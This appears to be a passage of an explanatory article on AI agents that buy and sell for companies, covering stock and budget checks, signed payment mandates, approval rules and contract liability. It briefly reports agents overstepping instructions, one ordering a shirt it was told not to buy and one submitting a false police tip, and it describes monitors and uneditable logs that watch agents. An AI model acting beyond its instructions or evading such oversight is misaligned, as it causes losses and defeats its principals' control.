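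Before the agent promises anything, software should look up the stock and the budget and insert the figures itself. If there are 620 brackets on the shelf and 500 belong to an existing order, the agent can offer 120. The system has to reserve those 120 when the agent offers them, or the agent may promise them to another customer too. It should likewise exclude from the available budget any money that the company has committed but not yet paid.

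Every message should say that an AI agent wrote it and for which company, and give the name and phone number of an employee who can confirm or correct it. The mail server should add these lines and hold back any message that the agent has signed with an employee's name. Some recipients may answer an AI more slowly, as the café's agent expected, but anyone with an urgent question can phone the employee. A customer who receives unfamiliar bank details can also phone to check them, if the company's website lists the same number. The employee must know about this role and be able to stop the agent.

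Finally, the company needs a log that the agent can't edit, recording each message, the data behind it and any approval, and a person or program has to read it. Andon Labs runs other language models alongside its agents to look for misconduct in short, overlapping stretches of their messages. These monitors often have too little context to tell whether a statement is true, so the firm periodically gives longer stretches to a reasoning model. A simpler way to check promises is to compare every date, price and quantity in the log with the order system each night. A nightly list of the websites where the agent submitted a form could have revealed the police tip the next morning.

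For the equipment maker, the rules might look like this:

| Message | What software checks first | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Request for a quote | It contains no order and no promise | Agent |
| Order up to 500 euros from a listed supplier | The month's remaining budget | Agent |
| Larger order, or a new supplier | The budget, and evidence for the supplier's claims | Employee |
| Delivery date for a customer | Unreserved stock and the record of similar orders | Agent if the records support the date, otherwise an employee |
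| Guarantee with a penalty | The same, and the cost of being late | Employee |
| Statement to an authority | That a named employee has read it | The same employee, who signs it |
| Job offer or contract of more than three months | Nothing; the agent may only draft it | Manager |

### What a signed mandate proves

The workshop can't see a mandate in the company's own software. Google's Agent Payments Protocol turns part of it into signed records that the seller and the payment companies can check. In Google's September 2025 version, a user who won't be present for the purchase signs an intent mandate, which sets out what the agent may buy and under what conditions, such as a maximum price and an expiry date. If the user is present, the merchant signs the exact contents and price of the cart, and then the user signs the same cart. The bank or card network receives a separate payment mandate,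 which shows that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes an agent that is told to find a shirt for less than $30 but not buy it, and orders one anyway. The retailer can show a valid order, the agent's provider can show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service can show the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task. The retailer accepted the order because the user had given the agent general access to the account, perhaps weeks earlier, and the instruction not to buy never left the provider's system.

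The article argues that closing this gap requires a signed record that ties the user's account to a particular agent and a particular task, with limits for that task alone. The companies' records must also refer to each other, and somebody has to check the limits before each action. If one company skips the check, the signature will help to settle any later dispute but won't prevent the purchase.

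Other gaps would remain even if everyone checked. Software can make mistakes when it translates the user's request into limits. The user is supposed to approve the translation, but that helps only if the user reads it. In the bracket order, the mandate might allow 500 brackets to a certain drawing for at most 20,000 euros. The payment company can check the price against that limit, but it can't tell whether the agent attached last year's drawing by mistake. If the workshop signs a cart that promises a tolerance of 0.05 mm, the signature doesn't make the claim more likely to be true, just as with an agent card. Payment records also don't cover false tips to the police or promises that involve no payment, such as a delivery date.

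In the US, the AI AGENT Act, a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records of what they do. It would also direct NIST to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user gave an agent authority. According to Fortune, the bill would not expressly require a chain of evidence covering all the companies involved.

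### Whether people read what they approve

Several of these safeguards require an employee's approval, and a common objection is that people soon stop reading what they approve. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* partly supports this. New users of the company's coding agent let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving every step to watching and stepping in. That is reasonable for programming, where most mistakes are reversible, but it is too late to step in once an email has reached a customer.

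Handing the approvals to another AI agent has worked poorly so far. In *Project Vend*, an AI "CEO" had to approve the shop agent's financial decisions. It denied more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but granted about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic points out that the two agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots.

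The reviewer's rejection of the email to MIT is evidence against this objection, although one success doesn't show how many bad messages human reviewers let through. How well review works depends largely on the number of requests. An employee who gets a hundred a day and needs three minutes for each would have to spend five hours reviewing them, which almost nobody will do. If the mandate lets the agent handle the routine requests and only five are left, reviewing them takes 15 minutes. The objection is therefore a good reason not to require approval for everything, but only a weak reason to let the agent place a 20,000-euro order without it.

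A company can also measure whether its employees read the requests. Once or twice a month, it can slip in one with a deliberate mistake, such as an outdated drawing or a delivery date that the stock records contradict, and cancel it if an employee approves it. If employees approve half of these, their approval is a weak check, and the company should send them fewer requests or change the form. The form should show the workshop's own email next to the agent's summary and leave the tolerance and delivery date blank, so that employees at least have to open the email to copy them.

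## Who bears the loss in law

An AI agent can't pay damages, because it has no legal personality and owns nothing. If the bracket order goes wrong, the loss falls on the equipment maker, the workshop or the company that provides the agent. Courts apply one set of rules if the workshop made a false claim about its tolerance, and another if the equipment maker's own agent ordered too many brackets or promised a customer something impossible.

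### When the brackets don't match the claim

In the United States, Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code governs sales of goods in every state except Louisiana. A seller's factual statement about the goods becomes an express warranty if it forms part of the basis of the bargain. The seller doesn't have to use the word "warranty" or intend to give one. "These brackets will be within 0.05 mm" is a warranty, while "our quality is second to none" is only sales talk. If the workshop supplies a trial part as a model for the order, it also warrants that the other brackets will match that part.

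An honest mistake is no defence to a warranty claim, so warranty is usually the buyer's easiest route. The statement about ISO 9001 is harder to treat as a warranty, because it describes the workshop and not the brackets. The buying agent can reduce the doubt by writing both statements into the purchase order. This also helps if the workshop's terms include the common clause that the written contract replaces everything the parties said before.

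A buyer who pays in advance still has the right to inspect the goods before accepting them. It can generally reject a delivery that differs from the contract in any respect, though the seller may get a chance to fix the problem. Once the buyer has accepted the goods, it must report a defect within a reasonable time of when it should have found the problem, or lose every remedy. Leaving a delivery uninspected for three months can therefore damage the buyer's claim more than failing to check the supplier's workshop before ordering.

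English law is similar. Under the Sale of Goods Act 1979, goods must match their description, and the buyer gets a reasonable opportunity to examine them. A buyer who keeps them too long without complaining can no longer reject them, but can still claim damages. A business buyer can't reject goods over a defect so slight that rejection would be unreasonable.

If the two companies are in different countries, a UN sales convention may apply instead. Germany, France and China are members of the convention but India is not, according to the September 2026 status table from the UN's trade law commission (UNCITRAL, 2026). Under the convention, the buyer must examine the goods as soon as practicable and report defects within a reasonable time, and within two years at the latest. A seller who knew of the defect and didn't disclose it can't rely on these deadlines.

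None of these sales rules fits the freight agent, because it sells a service. If it gives a wrong quote, its provider's liability depends mostly on the terms of service and on whether the provider took reasonable care.

### Fraud and carelessness

A warranty claim may be worth little if the contract caps the workshop's liability. The buyer can then consider suing for misrepresentation, a false statement of fact that led it to make the contract. The reason the statement was false matters for this claim.

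A seller commits fraud if it knows that its statement is false or doesn't care whether it is true, as the House of Lords held in *Derry v Peek* (1889). A seller that is only careless can be liable for negligent misstatement, but not for fraud. In England, the Misrepresentation Act 1967 requires the seller to prove that it had reasonable grounds to believe its statement. In the US, the buyer usually has to prove carelessness, and many states don't let one party to a contract sue the other for negligent misstatement if the loss is purely financial.

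| Why the workshop's claim was false | Breach of warranty | Negligent misstatement | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| It knew that its machine held only 0.1 mm | Yes | Yes, but fraud is the stronger claim | Yes |
| It had no idea and didn't care | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It had made ten good parts and assumed that 500 would be the same | Yes | Probably | No |
| A recently calibrated gauge gave false readings | Yes | No | No |

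Damages for breach of warranty and for misrepresentation can also differ in amount. Suppose the brackets are useless and the equipment maker buys replacements from its usual supplier for 28,000 euros. Warranty damages put the buyer where it would be if the workshop's claim had been true. It gets 20,000 for the price paid, 8,000 for the extra cost of the replacements and 10,000 for the delay, a total of 38,000. English damages for misrepresentation put the buyer where it would be if the workshop had never made the claim. It would then have paid its usual supplier 28,000 anyway, so it gets only the 20,000 price and 10,000 for the delay, a total of 30,000. Many US states allow the higher sum for fraud.

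The buyer can recover the 10,000 euros for the delay under a warranty only if the workshop had reason to expect such a loss. The agent should therefore say in the order that late or faulty brackets will hold up a customer's machine.

Fraud is harder to prove when the workshop's own AI sales agent invented the tolerance. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts chaired by one of England's most senior judges, published a statement on liability for AI harms. It isn't binding, but English courts have followed the group's work before. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, the taskforce thinks a court would probably treat a chatbot's statements on a business's website as the business's own. But to prove deceit, the English civil claim for fraud, a claimant must show that somebody knew enough about what the AI would say and intended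 others to act on it, or was reckless about its truth.

A workshop that lets an AI write its sales emails might thus escape a fraud claim that it would have lost if an employee had written the same words. This protection should shrink with every complaint. A workshop that keeps the agent running after five customers have reported the same invented tolerance looks reckless. The warranty claim doesn't depend on who wrote the emails or whether the workshop was reckless, which is another reason to put the tolerance in the order.

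### Statements that only software read

Misrepresentation also requires reliance, meaning that the statement influenced the buyer's decision. If only the buying agent read the workshop's email, and nobody at the equipment maker did, the workshop could argue that it had not deceived any person.

That argument failed in England in *Renault UK v Fleetpro* (2007). A company had ordered cars through Renault's ordering system using the code for a discount meant for members of an airline pilots' association. The High Court judge saw no objection in principle to holding that someone can make a fraudulent misrepresentation to a machine, if the machine would have handled the order differently with the correct information. The ordering system followed fixed rules, so its response to the true facts was easy to establish. A buyer that uses a language model may have to show that the model would probably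 have chosen another supplier if given the true facts.

Another difficulty is that a careful agent never fully believes the claim. If its log records a 65% chance that the workshop is capable, the workshop's lawyers will quote that figure. Courts have been fairly lenient with parties who doubted what they were told. In *CBS v. Ziff-Davis* (1990), New York's highest court let a buyer sue on a warranty even though it had doubted the seller's figures before closing the deal, because the buyer had paid for the promise that they were true. In *Zurich v Hayward* (2016), an insurer settled with an injured man despite suspecting that he was exaggerating, and the UK Supreme Court let the insurer undo the settlement once it could prove the fraud.

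The buyer's failure to check is rarely a complete defence either. In *Redgrave v Hurd* (1881), a solicitor overstated the income of his practice. The English Court of Appeal let the buyer out of the contract even though he hadn't studied the papers that would have revealed the truth. US courts generally take the same view of fraud unless the falsehood was obvious, though some expect experienced businesses to investigate warning signs. For negligent misstatement, the buyer's carelessness can reduce its damages. If a court put a quarter of the blame on the equipment maker, damages of 30,000 euros would fall to 22,500.

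Checking a supplier's claim can even weaken the buyer's legal case if the claim proves false. In *Attwood v Small* (1838), the buyers of some mines sent their own experts to verify the seller's figures, and the House of Lords held that they had relied on those experts instead of the seller. The workshop might similarly argue that the equipment maker relied on its laboratory's report about the trial part instead of the workshop's claim. To show reliance in English law, a buyer need only show that the claim was one of its reasons for buying, so the equipment maker should keep the tolerance among its written selection criteria. The risk is much too small to justify skipping the test.

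A correction can defeat the company's claim even if only the agent sees it. Suppose the workshop writes before the order that it can hold only 0.1 mm after all, but the agent leaves this out of its summary. Under section 15 of the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, a company can receive an electronic record even if no individual is aware of it, so the company would find it very hard to claim that the workshop misled it.

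### When the agent orders too much

Suppose the equipment maker's agent asks for a quote for 500 brackets but then orders 5,000 because of duplicated stock records. At 40 euros each, the bill is 200,000 euros instead of 20,000.

Under section 14 of the same US Act, electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did, so the lack of human approval won't cancel the order. The drafters describe such an agent as a tool of the person who uses it, and say the intention to contract comes from how the machine is programmed and used. They also foresaw in 1999 that software might one day learn and act autonomously, and left courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent. Every state except New York has adopted the Act, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

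The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also applies in New York. Under the Act, an electronic agent's involvement does not invalidate a contract, so long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. Other law determines attribution, and courts can usually attribute the action to a company because it chose to connect the agent to its ordering system.

Calling software an "agent" is misleading in the law of agency, where an agent is a person whom another person authorises to act. An employee who exceeds that authority doesn't always bind the employer. But the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency* (2006) classes computer programs as instruments, which can be neither principals nor agents. A company therefore can't avoid being bound simply by saying that its software exceeded its authority. It can rely on its internal limits against the workshop mainly if the workshop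 knew or should have known of them.

In July 2024, UNCITRAL adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can enact as a statute. Article 7 attributes an automated system's action according to whatever procedure the parties agreed on. If they didn't agree on one, it attributes the action to the person who uses the system to take it. An unexpected result doesn't change the attribution. In its guide to the law, UNCITRAL (2025) lists factors that may help identify that person, such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited.

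Article 8, which countries can leave out, protects a company from some of its system's surprises. The other party can't rely on an action if two conditions hold:

- The company could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The other party knew, or should have known, that the company did not expect it.

The order for 5,000 brackets probably meets both conditions, because the workshop had just quoted for 500. An order for 600 probably doesn't, since buyers often change quantities by that much. If the agent had asked for a quote for 5,000 from the start, the workshop would have had no reason to suspect an error. US and English courts can reach similar results without the model law, because they can release a party from a contract it made by serious mistake if the other side knew about the mistake.

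A UN General Assembly resolution of December 2024 recommends that countries consider the *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, which has no legal force until a country enacts it. UNCITRAL's September 2026 table shows no enactments of it, but the table's columns stop at a 2022 model law, so a country could have enacted the newer one without appearing there. In a May 2026 note, UNCITRAL describes the uptake of its electronic commerce texts as uneven and outlines a plan to combine them, including the 2024 model law, in a single text.

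Companies don't have to wait, because the European Law Institute is working with UNCITRAL to draft contract terms that businesses could adopt themselves. The May 2026 draft, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), which the institute has not yet approved, offers several ways to handle an "unexpected outcome". In one version, a company can get out of an unexpected order only if it notifies the other side promptly. In another, it can object, but both sides have to agree to cancel. The first version is better for a buyer, because a workshop with a profitable order has little reason to agree to cancel it.

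Even if the company is bound by the order, cancelling quickly reduces the loss. If it cancels the 4,500 unwanted brackets before the workshop buys any metal, the workshop loses only its profit, which at 15% would be 27,000 euros. Once the workshop has made these custom parts, the loss is close to the full price of 180,000 euros.

The equipment maker includes a line in its agent's enquiries saying that only a numbered purchase order counts, which should help for the same reason. A workshop that has read the line can hardly claim it thought an unnumbered email was an order. But the protection weakens if the equipment maker regularly pays for unnumbered orders, since the workshop may then reasonably conclude that the rule no longer applies.

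Promises to customers follow the same pattern. If the agent guarantees delivery in three weeks and the machine takes five, the company has broken its contract, even though software chose the date. A customer who talks an agent into an absurd promise, such as one Andon Labs agent's agreement to sell a Cybertruck for $1, would have a much weaker case, because any reasonable buyer would know that the owner didn't expect it.

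### Two cases about automated mistakes

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a man whose grandmother had died asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot's answer was that he could buy a normal ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. The airline refused to pay. It argued that it wasn't liable for information from the chatbot, and the tribunal understood this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

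The Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia called this a remarkable submission and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. The customer had no reason to check one part of the website against another. He won 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

The decision gets more attention than its legal weight justifies, because it comes from a small claims tribunal and binds no other court. It concerns a consumer who read the chatbot's answer himself, so it doesn't settle whether a business may rely on such an answer without checking, or whether one AI agent's reliance on another counts in law. The tribunal based its ruling on carelessness and didn't decide whether a chatbot can make a contract. It had no evidence about how the chatbot worked.

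*Quoine v B2C2* (2020) carries more weight because it comes from Singapore's highest court. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017, a fault on Quoine's side cut part of its system off from outside prices, and the exchange began to close customers' positions automatically. B2C2's trading program sold those customers ether at about ten bitcoin per ether, roughly 250 times the market rate. B2C2's programmer had set that price as a fallback for when the exchange offered too little data. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

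Quoine argued that the trades were void because the customers had bought by mistake. No human knew about the trades as they happened, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted. Four of the five judges chose the programmer's, because the programs were deterministic (the same input always gave the same output). He had not set the price to exploit anyone's mistake, so the trades stood and Quoine had broken its contract by reversing them. Lord Mance dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the prices, and would have allowed the reversal.

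The majority's test is hard to apply to a language model. Nobody programs such an agent to order 5,000 brackets, and the employee who wrote its instructions may never have thought about quantities. The court did not have to decide how to treat such software. UNCITRAL considered a rule on how to establish what a company knows when only its system acted, but left the question to judges. If the workshop's sales agent confirms the order for 5,000 within a second, Lord Mance's approach seems more workable, because a court can ask what a sensible person in the workshop's position would have noticed.

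### Getting money back from the AI provider

A company that has to pay for its agent's mistake will want to recover the loss from the provider. The model law leaves such claims to other law. Foley & Lardner warn that providers' standard contract terms typically cap liability at the fees paid and exclude consequential losses, such as excess stock and lost production.

If the equipment maker pays 200 euros a month for its agent, a cap of one year's fees would be 2,400 euros, just over 1% of the 180,000 euros it could lose on the unwanted brackets. English courts can strike down an unreasonable limit in standard terms, but US courts usually enforce a limit that a business has accepted. A company can ask for a higher cap before signing, but a small customer will rarely get one.

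The company also has to show that the provider's product caused the loss. The model may have reasoned badly, the stock records may have contained duplicates, an employee may have set the wrong limits, or nobody may have been supervising. Each possibility suggests that a different party is at fault, and more than one may apply.

Rerunning the agent with and without the duplicated records can help narrow this down. If it orders 5,000 brackets in 18 of 20 runs with the duplicates, and 500 in all 20 runs without them, the duplicates are an important cause. The provider may still share the blame if it promised that the agent would detect them. The test has to happen soon, because the provider may withdraw the model.

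Product liability law mainly protects people who suffer physical harm. New EU rules, which apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly cover software, but only individuals can claim, for injury, damage to private property or loss of personal data. A worker injured by a faulty bracket could claim if software contributed to the injury, but the equipment maker couldn't use the rules to recover its 20,000 euros. In the US, a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim over the chatbot app Character.AI to proceed in May 2025. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case produced no final ruling.

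### Whether the law needs new duties

California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation or foreseeability, or show that others were at fault. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition narrow but targeted. It removes one defence without creating a new claim, so an injured party still has to prove the elements of an existing claim. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* lists the state's labour federation among the bill's supporters and its Chamber of Commerce among the opponents.

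The UK taskforce concluded that English law can already resolve most disputes about AI. It also found that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for downstream harm they couldn't foresee, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* (2026).

The best argument for keeping the current law is that it already puts the loss on a party who can prevent it. The equipment maker chose to use an agent, set its spending limit and benefits from the savings. If special rules applied to AI, the validity of an order might depend on whether a person or a program had sent it, and the workshop often can't tell. UNCITRAL avoided creating two sets of contract law for this reason. Businesses that dislike the standard rules can agree on others.

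People who want new duties reply that the deployer often can't prevent the loss, because it can limit spending but can't inspect or repair the model. Suppose one flaw costs 1,000 customers 20,000 euros each. If liability is capped at 2,400 euros per customer, the provider pays at most 2.4 million of the 20 million lost. If fixing the flaw in advance would have cost 5 million, the capped liability alone gives the provider no reason to fix it. For some failures, no party is obviously responsible. Reid and colleagues point out that interactions between agents can cause failures outside any single organisation's controls.

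It can also be hard to prove what caused an AI harm and who should pay. In *Clearer guidance needed on AI harms*, Ian Jeffery, head of the Law Society of England and Wales, calls for this to be made easier. The EU's new product liability rules make it easier for individuals, because courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and can sometimes presume a defect. A separate EU proposal would have provided similar help with other claims about AI, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

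Existing law seems good enough for disputes between the equipment maker and the workshop. Both companies chose to deal with each other, and a court can usually decide who should have noticed the error. The case for new duties on providers is stronger, particularly for a duty to preserve logs and hand them over after a loss. That duty would cost little and wouldn't require legislators to decide in advance who is to blame. Higher liability is harder to judge, because providers would have more reason to fix flaws but would pass some of the cost on to customers, including careful ones.

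### Records that prove the case

Moffatt won partly because he had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Air Canada referred to its terms but didn't give the tribunal the relevant part. A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law* says evidence and causation will be central in disputes about AI, and lists record-keeping and due diligence among the practical safeguards.

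| What the equipment maker has to prove | Records to keep |
|---|---|
| What the workshop claimed | The original emails, dated copies of its web pages, and the purchase order that repeats the claims |
| That the claim affected the decision | The selection criteria in force that day, and a log of when the agent received each claim |
| That the brackets were bad | The measurements, the gauge's calibration certificate and the brackets themselves |
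| That it complained in time | The delivery note and the dated complaint |
| How much it lost | The payment record, the invoice for replacements and the customer's claim for the delay |
| What the workshop knew about the agent's limits | The enquiry with the line about numbered orders, and the workshop's reply |
| Why the agent ordered too much | The model version, instructions, stock data, tool calls and any approval, including what the employee saw |

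For the last row, a log that the agent can't edit is better evidence than the agent's own explanation. The provider may hold some of these records, so the contract should give the company access to them and require the provider to cooperate in an investigation.

Under the US Act, a court can't exclude a record solely because it is electronic, but the company still has to show that the record is authentic and be able to open it. The usual time limit for a contract claim is four years for sales of goods in the US and six years in England. The Act's drafters warn that a company may change its computer systems more than once in five to ten years. The equipment maker should therefore export the log in a common format after each large order and keep it for at least six years, even if it changes its AI provider.
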